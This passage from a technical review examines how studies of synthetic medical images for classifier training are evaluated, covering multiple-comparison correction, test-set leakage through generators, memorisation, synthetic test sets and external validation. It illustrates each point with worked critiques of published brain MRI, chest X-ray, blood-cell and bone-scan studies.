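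### Deciding before the test

Researchers can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by naming a primary outcome before anyone sees the test results, specifying one synthetic condition, one classifier and one measure. That single comparison needs no correction, and they can report everything else as exploratory.

Often the team doesn't know which condition to name. It can then try all of them on validation images, which are real images set aside from training, and take only the best one to the test set. Even if none of the four conditions has any effect, the best one's validation gain will average about one standard error. Its average gain on the test set will be zero, because the test images played no part in the choice. The real-only arm should get as many attempts as the synthetic arm. If the synthetic arm can choose from four ratios, the real-only arm should choose from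 four strengths of classical augmentation or four sets of class weights.

This works only if the validation and test images are different. In the facial phenotyping study, the researchers used the same real images to choose each network's checkpoint (the saved version to keep) and to measure the accuracy they reported. Khan and bin Aslam used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, but they describe all 7,200 of their scans as either training or test images and do not say which ones they used for validation.

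### The brain MRI study of May 2026

The study by Noriega Cedeño has more of these safeguards than most. It used BRISC 2025, a public collection of brain scans with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each scan shows a glioma, a meningioma, a pituitary tumour or no tumour, in one of three planes. The study trained each of its twelve GANs on 310 to 521 real scans of one class in one plane.

There were four synthetic conditions: one or two synthetic scans per real scan, with or without filtering. The filter discarded the 8% of candidates that least resembled real scans and then picked a varied selection from the rest. Three kinds of classifier trained under each condition and on real scans alone, with ten seeds each:

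- a random forest, which is a vote among 500 decision trees, working from features that a network pretrained on everyday photographs had extracted
- a small convolutional network, trained from scratch
- MobileViTV2, a network pretrained on everyday photographs

Noriega Cedeño tested significance with a case-level permutation test. Each of the 5,000 shuffles swapped the two arms' results at random on each test scan, for all ten seeds together. Noriega Cedeño then corrected the p-values with Holm's method, separately for each kind of classifier. The table gives the results for tumour accuracy in percentage points.

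| Classifier and real-only accuracy | Synthetic scans per real scan | Difference between published averages | Reported gain | 95% interval | Significant after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 80.69% | 1 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −1.18 to 0.36 | no |
| | 2 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −1.29 to 0.56 | no |
| | 1, filtered | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.99 to −0.27 | no |
| | 2, filtered | −0.40 | −0.40 | −1.38 to 0.57 | no |
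| Small network, 93.92% | 1 | +1.00 | +0.57 | −0.11 to 1.25 | no |
| | 2 | +1.07 | +0.72 | −0.02 to 1.49 | no |
| | 1, filtered | +0.78 | +0.59 | −0.04 to 1.24 | no |
| | 2, filtered | +0.75 | +0.63 | −0.04 to 1.33 | no |
| MobileViTV2, 94.18% | 1 | +0.73 | +0.88 | 0.36 to 1.42 | yes |
| | 2 | +0.78 | +0.96 | 0.38 to 1.58 | yes |
| | 1, filtered | +0.80 | +1.02 | 0.54 to 1.54 | yes |
| | 2, filtered | +0.52 | +0.77 | 0.27 to 1.32 | no |

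The random forest showed no significant improvement on any measure. Its only significant change was a fall of 1.98 points in F1 for pituitary tumours, with one filtered synthetic scan per real scan.

The small network's gains were consistent but not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all four intervals include zero even without correction. Its arms also differed in how long they trained. The paper emphasises that the synthetic arms reached their best checkpoint 42% to 64% earlier, after 63 to 102 epochs instead of 177. But adding one synthetic scan per real scan roughly doubles the number of scans in an epoch, and adding two roughly triples it. Measured in weight updates, the synthetic arms trained for the equivalent of about 190 to 204 real-only epochs before reaching their best checkpoint. The real-only arm had a limit of 200 epochs, and its average of 177 suggests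 that some runs came close to that limit.

For MobileViTV2, Noriega Cedeño avoided this problem by capping every arm at 1,705 steps and using the same batch size for all of them. With one synthetic scan per real scan, each batch of 128 held 64 of each. Longer training therefore can't explain MobileViTV2's gains, which makes them the study's best evidence.

#### The corrected p-value

The largest MobileViTV2 gain has a corrected p-value of 0.0104, which is probably the lowest the procedure could have produced. With 5,000 shuffles, the smallest possible uncorrected p-value is about 0.0002. Four conditions scored on 13 measures (seven for the tumour and six for the viewing plane) would make 52 comparisons, and 52 times 0.0002 is 0.0104. Correcting across all three classifiers together, with 156 comparisons, would raise the p-value to about 0.03.

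Noriega Cedeño names tumour accuracy as the primary outcome but corrects for multiple comparisons across accuracy and the secondary measures together. If the correction had covered only the four accuracy comparisons for each classifier, all four MobileViTV2 gains would probably have been significant. The random forest's loss of 1.10 points would have been borderline.

#### 1.02 points or 0.80?

Averaged over ten seeds, MobileViTV2 scored 94.18% without synthetic scans and 94.98% with one filtered scan per real scan. The difference is 0.80 points, but the reported gain is 1.02 points. According to a note in the paper, the reported gain is not simply the difference between the averages, but the note doesn't explain why.

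By the paper's description, the two figures should be equal, because the test statistic is the difference between the arms' average scores over the seeds, and both arms used the same ten seeds and 1,000 scans. For the random forest, they match in all four conditions. For the two neural networks, they never match. The reported gains are smaller than the differences for the small network and larger for MobileViTV2. Rounding can't explain this, and neither can a single wrong baseline, because the four MobileViTV2 gains imply baselines ranging from 93.93% to 94.03%. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs of the networks, but this can't be confirmed from the paper.

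The discrepancy affects the conclusion. If the gain were 0.80 with the same standard error, the original p-value would be about 0.002. The result would remain significant after correction for four comparisons, but probably not for 52.

#### What the interval covers

The interval of 0.54 to 1.54 comes from resampling the test scans while keeping the trained networks fixed, so it includes the uncertainty from the choice of scans but not from retraining the networks. The uncertainty from the choice of scans is small because each arm's result is an average over ten networks. Individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.69 points in the real-only arm and 0.50 in the filtered arm, so retraining adds a standard error of about 0.27. Combining the two sources gives an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.75 around a gain of 1.02, or 0.1 to 1.5 around a gain of 0.80. Neither interval includes variation between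 GANs, because each GAN was trained only once.

The study also did not compare synthetic scans with classical augmentation, as the paper acknowledges. The small gain it found is therefore over real scans alone, and flips or slight rotations might have achieved as much.

#### The duplicate scans

Before training the classifiers, Noriega Cedeño checked whether any scan was in both the training and test sets. The training set had 104 images that matched a test image pixel for pixel, 97 of meningiomas and 7 of pituitary tumours. Removing them left 4,896 training scans. A network can memorise such images, so leaving them in could have inflated the accuracy of every arm, especially for meningiomas, which make up 306 of the test scans.

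The check also flagged 356 close matches by a coarse image fingerprint and five by network features. The study kept these scans and did not repeat the analysis without them. BRISC has no patient identifiers, so different slices from one patient could be in both the training and test sets. The paper describes removing the exact duplicates from the classifiers' training set, but if the GANs had already trained on them, the synthetic scans could still carry information about the test set. Noriega Cedeño reduced that risk by rejecting synthetic scans whose fingerprints closely matched any real training or test scan of the same class and plane.

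### A chest X-ray study and its largest gain

Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues (2024) also tested many conditions in *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, but their abstract summarises the results by the largest gain, an F1 improvement of 0.150 (p = 0.0031). They used one-tailed t-tests with Bonferroni correction.

They used a diffusion model to generate X-rays from disease names, and trained one classifier to detect pneumonia and another to detect five chest conditions. They varied both the share of real training data and the amount of synthetic data, with two runs per setting. These are the pneumonia results:

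| Real data used | F1, real only | Best F1 with synthetic X-rays | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.161 | 0.151 | 0.0031 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.276 | 0.181 | 0.0512 |
| 100% | 0.326 | 0.344 | 0.018 | 0.107 |

The headline gain comes from the first row, where the real-only classifier was trained on about 220 X-rays and found almost no pneumonia. The gain in the second row is larger, but its p-value is just above 0.05, so the "maximum" is the largest statistically significant gain. Choosing a gain this way makes it especially likely to be an overestimate, because it favours settings in which chance raised the average and kept the two runs close together. The headline doesn't cover the results with all the real data, where neither classifier improved significantly. The five-condition classifier's score rose from 0.310 to 0.354 (p = 0.099) on a test set of 235 X-rays.

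A one-tailed test looks for an effect in one direction only, here an improvement. When the measured gain is positive, its p-value is half that of a two-tailed test on the same data. For example, a gain of 1.8 standard errors has a one-tailed p-value of 0.036 and a two-tailed one of 0.072. But a one-tailed test for improvement can never identify harm. The random forest's loss of 1.10 points in the brain MRI study would have had a one-tailed p-value of about 0.99 and looked like an ordinary failure to improve. That might be acceptable to a hospital that would reject a generator whether it was useless or harmful, but the difference is important to researchers trying to establish good practice, as Prakash and colleagues were.

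The paper also does not report how many comparisons its Bonferroni correction covers, and the reported p-value appears to be uncorrected. The published 95% interval for the headline gain runs from 0.099 to 0.202. With two runs per arm, that corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of 0.003 before correction. Correcting for the 11 main classification comparisons would raise it to 0.034, and also including the 16 segmentation comparisons would raise it to 0.084. A two-tailed test would double either figure.

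F1 also makes the gain harder to interpret. If a fifth of the test patients had pneumonia, a program that diagnosed it in every patient would have an F1 of 0.33, twice the 0.161 that the classifier reached with synthetic X-rays. The added images came from the prompt "pneumonia", so they changed the training set's class balance as well as its size. Prakash and colleagues do not describe a real-only arm that used class weights or a lower decision threshold, and either might have raised the baseline F1 of 0.010 without synthetic X-rays.

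## Keeping the test set real and separate from the generator

Fair controls and corrected p-values can't fix a comparison if information from the test images has already reached the models, a problem called leakage. Most warnings about leakage concern a single model whose score comes out too high. In a comparison of two arms, a leak that raises both scores equally leaves the gain unchanged, but one that reaches only the synthetic arm looks just like a benefit from synthetic images.

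| Path | Arms affected | Effect on the gain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator trains on all the data, before the split | synthetic | too high | split first, then train the generator on training patients only |
| One patient's images fall on both sides of the split | both | either way, often too small | put all of a patient's images on one side |
| Duplicates survive | both | either way, often too small | look for exact and near copies before splitting |
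| The team picks a generator checkpoint, filter or ratio by its test score | mainly synthetic | too high | choose on real validation images |
| Synthetic images enter the test set | mainly synthetic | usually too high | test on real images only |

### Generating before splitting

The best measurements of this error come from methods simpler than a GAN. SMOTE, a common way to enlarge a rare class in tabular data, creates a new case by interpolating between two similar real ones. If researchers apply it before separating the training and test sets, some new training cases will lie close to test cases.

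Demircioğlu (*Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, 2024) measured the effect on 15 datasets of radiomic features, which are numerical descriptions of the shape and texture of a region in a scan. Oversampling the whole dataset before cross-validation, instead of only the training folds, raised AUROC by up to 0.34. It produced AUROCs of up to 0.90 on random data, where a model's true AUROC is 0.5. The error grew with class imbalance, because a rarer class needs more synthetic cases. A comparison model trained and tested only on real data would not have had this error, so the whole error would have looked like a benefit of the synthetic data. Demircioğlu also checked 34 radiomics papers from 2023, and five appeared to make this mistake.

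Oversampling before splitting off the test set has misled a whole line of research. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele and colleagues (2020) re-examined studies that reported near-perfect predictions of preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. They could come close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), the problem affected more than 20 studies.

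Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, built pairs of models that differed only in whether they contained a particular error.

| Error | Task | Rise in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling before the split | recurrence of head and neck cancer, from CT | 71.2% |
| Classical augmentation before the split | two tissue patterns in lung cancer, from microscope slides | 46.0% |
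| Patches from one patient on both sides | the same two tissue patterns | 21.8% |
| Choosing predictive features before the split | three-year survival in head and neck cancer, from CT | 5.0% |

It is unclear from the abstract whether these are relative increases or percentage points. The team repeated the head and neck experiments 100 times, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001). However, the 71.2% comes from a dataset with only 24 recurrences, so it may not apply to larger datasets. The team trained each lung model only once, so the other two figures have no measure of variation between runs.

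None of these experiments used a generative model. The 46.0% figure is probably the closest parallel to leakage through a generator, since an altered copy of a test patch could end up in the training set. A GAN or diffusion model draws on many images, so it may leak less information about any one test patient, unless it memorises individual images.

### Memorisation

A generator memorises when it reproduces its training images. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on heart CT, knee MRI, brain MRI and chest X-rays, then generated as many images from each model as it had trained on. On average, 37.2% of the training images reappeared among the synthetic ones, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies.

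To find the copies, they trained a network to place altered versions of one image close together and different images far apart. They measured how similar each training image was to its nearest real validation image, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those similarities. Any synthetic image that resembled a training image more closely than this counted as a copy. The method found 81% to 100% of the copies that a person identified. Many copies were not exact; in the knee scans, they kept the overall structure but lost fine detail.

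If a generator memorises images, its copies do not bias the test as long as it was trained only on training patients. The copies then add little beyond what the classifier could learn from more training on the real images. But if the generator was also trained on test patients, the classifier can train on near-copies of their images, often labelled with the correct diagnosis.

Suppose a generator trains on 2,500 images, including the 500 test images, and reproduces 37.2% of its training images. About 186 test images then have a near-copy in the synthetic training set. If this raises accuracy on those images from 85% to 95%, the classifier trained with synthetic data gains 3.7 percentage points in overall test accuracy without getting any better at diagnosing new patients.

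The risk of memorisation is greatest for small datasets, where researchers most want synthetic images. Akbar, Wang and Eklund reached this conclusion about diffusion models when they compared them with GANs in *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023). Dar and colleagues also found that larger training sets, smaller networks and classical augmentation reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it. On chest X-rays, 54.5% of the diffusion model's images were copies, but a GAN produced almost none.

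Some teams remove synthetic images that look too much like test images. This is a useful check when the generator may have been trained on the test set, but it also lets the test set influence the training data, and it can miss altered copies. Keeping test patients out of the generator's training data is safer, but this can be impossible with a general-purpose generator, whose pretraining data may include a public test set. The only way to rule this out is to test on images that were never public, such as an external test set from another hospital's archive.

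### Shared patients and duplicates

When one patient's images fall on both sides of the split, the classifiers in both arms can recognise the patient instead of the disease. This raises both scores and often makes the measured gain too small. Suppose that without this overlap, the real-only arm would get 15% of test images wrong and the synthetic arm 14%. If 40% of the test images come from patients who are also in the training set, and both arms get all of these right, the error rates fall to 9% and 8.4%, and the gain shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.6.

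The effect of the patient overlap can also grow if the generator produces many variations on the shared patients, because the synthetic arm's training data then includes them more often than the real-only arm's does.

Duplicates cause the same problem, and splitting by patient won't catch a scan that appears under two patient numbers. Researchers therefore have to search the whole collection for duplicates before splitting it or training the generator. Exact copies, like the 104 in Noriega Cedeño's brain MRI data, are easy to find. Near-copies need a looser comparison, and the simplest way to handle them is to keep each group of suspected copies on the same side of the split.

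### Choices based on the test score

Training a generator produces many checkpoints, and a team may also try several prompts, filters and ratios of synthetic to real images. Choosing among these by the classifier's test score inflates the measured gain from synthetic data. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID against the test images is a subtler version of the same error. The real-only arm has no generator to tune, so this selection mostly benefits the synthetic arm.

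*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a study of how to assess generated chest X-rays proposed for a dataset, used separate images to fit the models, choose their settings, set the decision threshold and calculate the final scores. It used one real X-ray per patient and excluded 500 patients from the test set because the researchers had already used them in a pilot.

### CytoDiff: synthetic images in the test set

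Some diseases and cell types are so rare that a real test set seems impractical. Carreras Boada, Umer and Marr (2025) faced this problem in *CytoDiff* with white blood cells, which doctors examine to diagnose acute myeloid leukaemia. Their dataset had 18,365 single-cell images from 200 people. The largest of its 15 classes had 8,484 images and the smallest about 16.

The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion using up to 16 hand-picked real images per class, then generated up to 5,000 synthetic images per class. They trained two classifiers, ResNet-50 (a standard image network) and CLIP (which matches images to written descriptions). They used five-fold cross-validation, with 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

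If a fifth of the images are held out for testing, a class with 16 images has about three in the test set, so a single error would change that class's score by a third. The team wanted every class represented in every split, and put both real and synthetic images in the test sets. This made the classes much more equal in size, but the score then measured performance on a mix of real and synthetic images instead of on real images alone.

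With 5,000 synthetic images per class, the reported accuracy rose from 27.3% to 78.4% for ResNet-50 and from 61.8% to 76.8% for CLIP. The supplement tabulates the right and wrong predictions for the version with 3,000 per class. In that version, the real-only arm was tested on 18,372 real images (seven more than the dataset contains, so a few may appear twice). The other arm's test set also included 45,000 synthetic images, making it 71% synthetic.

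The tables don't separate real from synthetic answers, but they do set limits. CLIP correctly classified 5,836 typical lymphocytes, of which at most 3,000 were synthetic, so at least 2,836 were real. Repeating this for every class gives the possible range for real images:

| | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real-only arm, tested on real images | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| Arm with 3,000 synthetic images per class, tested on the mixture | 75.0% | 73.4% |
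| The same arm's possible accuracy on the real images | 45% to 97% | 55% to 100% |

The synthetic images may have helped or harmed CLIP. If its accuracy on real cells had stayed at 61.8%, it would have needed to classify about 78% of the synthetic cells correctly to reach the reported 73.4%. That is quite plausible, because CLIP scored 77% when Carreras Boada and colleagues trained it on synthetic images alone.

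ResNet-50 improved by at least 18 points on real cells, but its baseline of 27.3% was very poor. Calling every cell a segmented neutrophil, the most common class, would give the correct label 46% of the time. The researchers suspected that 100 epochs was too many. A shorter run or class weights might also have raised the baseline.

The evidence is weakest for the rare classes, which motivated the study. Only 16 of the 3,016 atypical lymphocytes in the mixed test set were real. ResNet-50 misclassified 375 of the 3,016, which could include all 16 real cells. The generator may also have trained on all 16, because the team picked 16 images per class and does not describe retraining the generator for each fold.

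A larger synthetic test set would not help, because its images would still come from the same generator as the training images. A high score would show that the classifier can recognise that generator's version of each cell. If the generator gives monoblasts an unusual background, the classifier can learn the background and still score well. Maleki and colleagues demonstrated a similar shortcut by training a classifier on real X-rays of children with pneumonia and healthy adults. It reached an F1 of 98.7% on test images from the same two sources, but correctly classified only 3.86% of healthy children.

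#### A skin-lesion study with the same problem

In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) tuned a generator on all 1,407 images of dark skin in their collection. They added 808 synthetic images to the 17,728 real ones before splitting the data. Accuracy rose from 85.45% on real images to 92.14% on the mixture, while AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948.

Only about 4% of the mixture was synthetic, so those images alone can't explain the rise in accuracy. Even if the classifier got every synthetic image right, it must have classified nearly 92% of the real ones correctly. But the two arms had different validation images and one run each, and the generator had already seen the dark-skin images in both sets. Shabu and colleagues call the result a "feasibility check" and list a test on real images alone as the first of their next steps.

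### What to do with 16 real images

Repeated patient-level splits let every real image serve as a test image while keeping that patient's images out of training. For a class with 16 images, pooling the predictions across folds gives 16 test results instead of three. More repeats reduce the effect of a lucky split, but there are still only 16 images, perhaps from fewer patients.

The confidence interval should reflect how few test images a class has. If a classifier gets 12 of 16 right, its sensitivity for that class is 75%, with an exact 95% interval of 48% to 93%. To show a significant gain with McNemar's exact test, the synthetic arm would have to correct at least six of the real-only arm's errors without making any new ones.

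Pooling related classes can give a more useful result. In the CytoDiff data, promyelocytes, bilobed promyelocytes, myelocytes and metamyelocytes are all immature cells of the same family. Together they have 146 images, although the largest class has only 70 and the smallest 16. Researchers should choose the groups on medical grounds before seeing any results. The pooled score measures how well the classifier recognises immature cells, so it does not support a claim about metamyelocytes in particular.

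Sometimes it is best to make no claim about the class. The team can still train on the class's images and publish the raw counts, such as "3 of 4 correct", so that later studies can combine them. A separate score on synthetic images may help with debugging, as long as it stays out of the main result.

### Retraining the generator in every fold

In a nested design, each patient serves as a test patient once, and the generator starts afresh each time. The order is:

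1. Link all images of the same patient, and find exact and near duplicates.
2. Divide the patients into outer folds, and set one fold aside for testing.
3. Divide the remaining patients into training and validation groups.
4. Train the generator on the training patients only, starting from weights that no patient in the study has influenced.
5. Generate and filter the synthetic images without using the test fold.
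6. Train both arms. Use real validation images to choose the checkpoint, filter, ratio and classifier settings.
7. Fix every choice, then score both arms once on the real images in the test fold.
8. Discard the generator and classifiers, and repeat from step 2 with the next fold.

The validation patients also have to stay out of the generator's training data, or the choices in step 6 will favour generators that memorise their training images. With classical augmentation, it is enough to keep each altered image in the same fold as its original. That doesn't work for a generated image, which has no single original because it can draw on all of the generator's training images. A team that wants to add the validation patients to the final training set has to retrain the generator as well.

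Training the generators takes most of the computing time. Each set of GANs in the brain MRI study took 162 hours to train. At that rate, five outer folds would take 810 hours on one graphics processor, and comparing three generator settings in each fold would take 2,430 hours. If the team also replaced the single validation group with five inner folds, it would need 75 sets of GANs to choose the settings and five more for the final models, which would take 12,960 hours, or about a year and a half.

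Full nesting is more practical for tabular data. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes five inner folds within each of five outer folds for health records. The researchers also rebalanced the outer test folds, so the cross-validation scores don't measure performance on the original mix of patients. They kept a separate test set for the final evaluation.

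An imaging team with less computing time can use one validation group per outer fold, fewer outer folds, or a pretrained generator that needs only light tuning. It can also split the patients once and train a single generator on the training group. The test is still valid with a single split, but it includes fewer patients and gives a wider interval. Training one generator on all the patients and reusing it in every fold also saves computing time, but every test fold then contains patients the generator was trained on.

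## Tests on data from other hospitals

Even a fully nested design tests the classifier on patients from the hospital that supplied its training images. Their scans come from the same machines, and their labels come from reports by the same radiologists. An external test set comes from another hospital, scanner or population, so it can show whether a gain from synthetic data holds there too.

Data from different hospitals can differ in many ways at once. In *Synthetically Enhanced*, Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, mostly of outpatients. They tested them on other CheXpert patients, on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from intensive care in Boston, and on a mixed collection from Emory University in Georgia. Radiologists had found nothing abnormal in 11% of the CheXpert training images, 33% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 47% of the Emory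 images. The same computer program extracted the labels from the written reports at all three hospitals, so the test gives little evidence of how the classifiers would do against labels produced in another way.

External tests can also expose shortcuts, such as the difference between children and adults that the pneumonia classifier of Maleki and colleagues relied on. A generator copies these shortcuts along with the anatomy. If X-rays from a ward with very ill patients carry a particular marker, synthetic X-rays of ill patients will often carry it too, and training on more of them strengthens the association. The gain from synthetic data then shrinks or reverses at a hospital that doesn't use the marker. But external tests can miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier that relies on the drain can still pass.

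### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

Khosravi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 72,053 CheXpert X-rays and generated ten synthetic versions of each, matching the original's diagnoses and the patient's age, sex and race. They then trained 11 classifiers, one on real images alone and the others on real images plus one to ten synthetic images for each real one. All 11 used classical augmentation. The table gives AUROC averaged over 14 labels.

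| Synthetic images per real image | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.749 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.795 (+0.012) | 0.753 (+0.004) | 0.740 (+0.001) |
| 3 | 0.803 (+0.020) | 0.766 (+0.017) | 0.753 (+0.014) |
| 10 | 0.804 (+0.021) | 0.770 (+0.021) | 0.756 (+0.017) |

With one synthetic image per real image, most of the gain on internal test data did not carry over to the other hospitals, but with ten, nearly all of it carried over. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. All the gains are also measured against the same real-only run.

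The diffusion model learned only from the classifier's own training collection, including the tenth that the team set aside for validation. The gain therefore can't come from a large outside source of images, so regularisation is a likely cause. Longer training is another likely cause if every arm ran for the same number of epochs, because adding synthetic images makes each epoch longer.

The averages also hide disagreement between conditions. These are the changes in AUROC with ten synthetic images per real one:

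| Condition | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural disease other than fluid | +0.091 | +0.059 | +0.048 |
| Lung lesion | +0.018 | +0.067 | +0.062 |
| Pneumonia | +0.028 | +0.046 | +0.048 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened centre of the chest) | +0.028 | −0.017 | −0.023 |

The internal test understated the gain for lung lesions. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, it showed an improvement, but both external tests showed a loss. The classifier trained only on real data performed close to chance on that condition at the other hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.529 and 0.582, so radiologists there may use the term differently. The same pattern would appear if the classifier relied on a shortcut in the Stanford data.

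### Gains that appear only at other hospitals

Moroianu and colleagues found that mixing synthetic X-rays with real ones did not improve the classifier's performance on MIMIC-CXR, the source of its training images, but did improve it on three of four external collections.

| Test images | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic pretraining, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.772 | 0.770 (−0.002) | 0.798 (+0.026) |
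| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 (+0.030) | 0.732 (+0.032) |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 (+0.035) | 0.726 (+0.065) |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 (+0.032) | 0.781 (+0.060) |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 (0.000) | 0.683 (+0.042) |

A team that tested only on MIMIC-CXR would have concluded that mixing was useless. Pretraining improved results on both the internal and external tests, but all four external gains were larger. Every pretraining gain was significant in the case-level tests, which don't account for variation between training runs.

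Even the classifier trained on synthetic images alone beat the real-only one on CheXpert (0.715) and PadChest (0.753), although it did worse on MIMIC-CXR. One possible reason is that the synthetic images were more varied, since they were spread far more evenly across racial groups and their generator had started from a model trained on general images. Another is that the real-only classifier had fitted its own hospital's data too closely. If so, stronger classical augmentation or a shorter training run might have achieved some of the same gain. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

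The two chest X-ray studies give no rule for predicting an external gain from an internal one. Khosravi and colleagues found that the external gain lagged behind the internal one at low ratios, and Moroianu and colleagues found an external gain where there was no internal gain.

### External to the generator as well

A test set can come from a different hospital than the classifier's real training images but the same hospital as the generator's. In a second experiment, Khosravi and colleagues trained classifiers on real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR plus synthetic X-rays from the generator they had trained on CheXpert. When they added all ten synthetic copies of the CheXpert training set, AUROC rose by 0.043 on CheXpert patients, but by only about 0.006 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.007 at Emory. A reader who checked only the source of the real training images would mistake the CheXpert result, the largest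 gain, for an external test.

The generator had not been trained on images from the CheXpert patients in that comparison. On the validation images, which it had been trained on, the gain was 0.070. Khosravi and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage through the synthetic images, and they recommend testing on data from a different source than the generator's training data. Some of the difference may instead come from the two sets of CheXpert patients being selected in different ways, although training on real images alone gave nearly equal scores on the two sets (0.764 and 0.758).

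The same experiment lets us compare synthetic images with more real ones. At Emory, the classifier trained on real MIMIC-CXR images scored 0.784, while the CheXpert classifier with its 720,000 synthetic images scored 0.756. The real training sets differed in more than size. The MIMIC-CXR set was about two and a half times as large as the CheXpert one, and it included both standard frontal views, whereas the CheXpert set had only one. The result still supports the team's advice to collect more real data first.

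### A bone-scan study with almost no baseline

In bone scintigraphy, a radioactive tracer collects where bone is active or damaged, and a camera records it. Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, considered a small hospital that wants a classifier but has few scans. They used 181 scans from Brescia in Italy as the local data and trained a GAN on scans from 9,170 patients in Vienna. The first task was to detect tracer uptake that suggests bone metastases. Only 11 of the 181 Brescia patients had such uptake.

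| Test cohort | Patients with suspicious uptake | AUROC, real only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Brescia (internal, cross-validated) | 11 of 181 | 0.436 (0.251–0.639) |
| Florence | 17 of 200 | 0.487 (0.333–0.647) |
| Vienna, later years | 614 of 2,446 | 0.618 (0.590–0.644) |
| Champalimaud Foundation, Portugal | 110 of 674 | 0.544 (0.500–0.592) |
| West China Hospital | 260 of 3,128 | 0.626 (0.590–0.662) |

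With 50 synthetic scans per real one, the average AUROC across the five cohorts rose by 0.33 (p < 0.0001), from 0.54, which is little better than guessing, to about 0.87.

That is a large and useful improvement, but it isn't comparable with a gain over a working classifier. The Brescia classifier had too few positive cases to learn from, only 11, compared with 1,055 in the Vienna collection. The interval around the Brescia classifier's AUROC of 0.436 includes 0.5, so the score doesn't show that it ranked patients backwards. The gain mostly measures how much the Vienna data help a hospital that has almost no data of its own. Classifiers trained on synthetic scans alone did about as well as those also trained on the Brescia scans, and better on the Brescia patients.

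A hospital could share a classifier instead of synthetic images. Haberl and colleagues had already trained one on the real Vienna scans, and they used it to discard any synthetic image that it classified differently from its intended label. None of their three training conditions used the real Vienna scans, so the results don't show whether the synthetic images did better or worse than sending that classifier to Brescia. Synthetic images may still be the better option if the receiving hospital wants to train its own model or combine data from several places.

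The second task was to detect uptake in the heart that suggests amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein. Of the 181 Brescia patients, 68 were positive. The real-only classifier already had AUROCs of 0.900 in Brescia, 0.968 in Florence and 0.978 in Vienna. Adding 100 synthetic scans per real one raised the AUROC by 0.05 on average. The Florence and Vienna AUROCs could rise by at most 0.032 and 0.022 before reaching 1, so most of the average gain must come from the internal test in Brescia.

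Haberl and colleagues call the other four cohorts external but warn that the Vienna cohort may not be, because the generator trained on earlier patients from the same hospital. Their p-values are also hard to interpret. For bone metastases, adding one synthetic scan for each real one raised AUROC by an average of 0.12, with p = 0.82. Under DeLong's test, which they used, a gain of that size would be highly significant in a cohort as large as Vienna's. The article also doesn't explain how a single p-value applies to five cohorts.

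In the later Vienna cohort, patients flagged for possible metastases by the classifier trained with synthetic scans died at 3.8 times the rate of the others. This shows that the classifier detects something clinically important. To show that the synthetic scans made it more useful, researchers would need the same figure for the classifier trained only on real scans.

### Statistical and clinical significance

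External collections are often very large, and a large test set can make a trivial gain statistically significant. Emory's 270,384 X-rays include 7,303 labelled as pneumonia. With the same spread as in the earlier example of DeLong's test, the standard error of an AUROC gain for pneumonia would be about 0.0012, so a gain of 0.0023 would be significant. In that example, which had 50 diseased images among 500, the gain had to reach 0.028.

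A p-value can also be small because of how it was calculated. Khosravi and colleagues report p < 0.01 for their gains with ten synthetic images per real one. They resampled the test results 1,000 times and compared the classifiers with a paired t-test. If the t-test treated the resamples as independent observations, its p-value depends on the number of resamples. Using a hundred times as many would cut the standard error to a tenth without adding any patients. A gain of 0.02 on test sets this large would probably be significant by a sound method too, but the reported p-values are not good evidence that it is.

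Converting a gain into patients helps show whether it is large enough to matter. One way is to compare sensitivity at a fixed specificity, which shows how many more sick patients the classifier finds at the same rate of false alarms. The table does this for pneumonia at Emory, where ten synthetic images per real one raised AUROC from 0.735 to 0.783. The calculation assumes that the classifier's scores for sick and healthy patients follow normal curves of equal width. About 270 in 10,000 Emory X-rays show pneumonia.

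| | AUROC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Cases found per 10,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.735 | 35% | 94 |
| Smallest significant gain | 0.737 | 35% | 95 |
| Ten synthetic images per real one | 0.783 | 43% | 116 |

All three rows also include about 970 false alarms. The smallest statistically significant gain finds one more case in 10,000 X-rays, which few hospitals would notice. The gain that Khosravi and colleagues measured would find about 22 more, though the classifier would still miss more than half of the cases. Pneumonia was also among the conditions that gained most.

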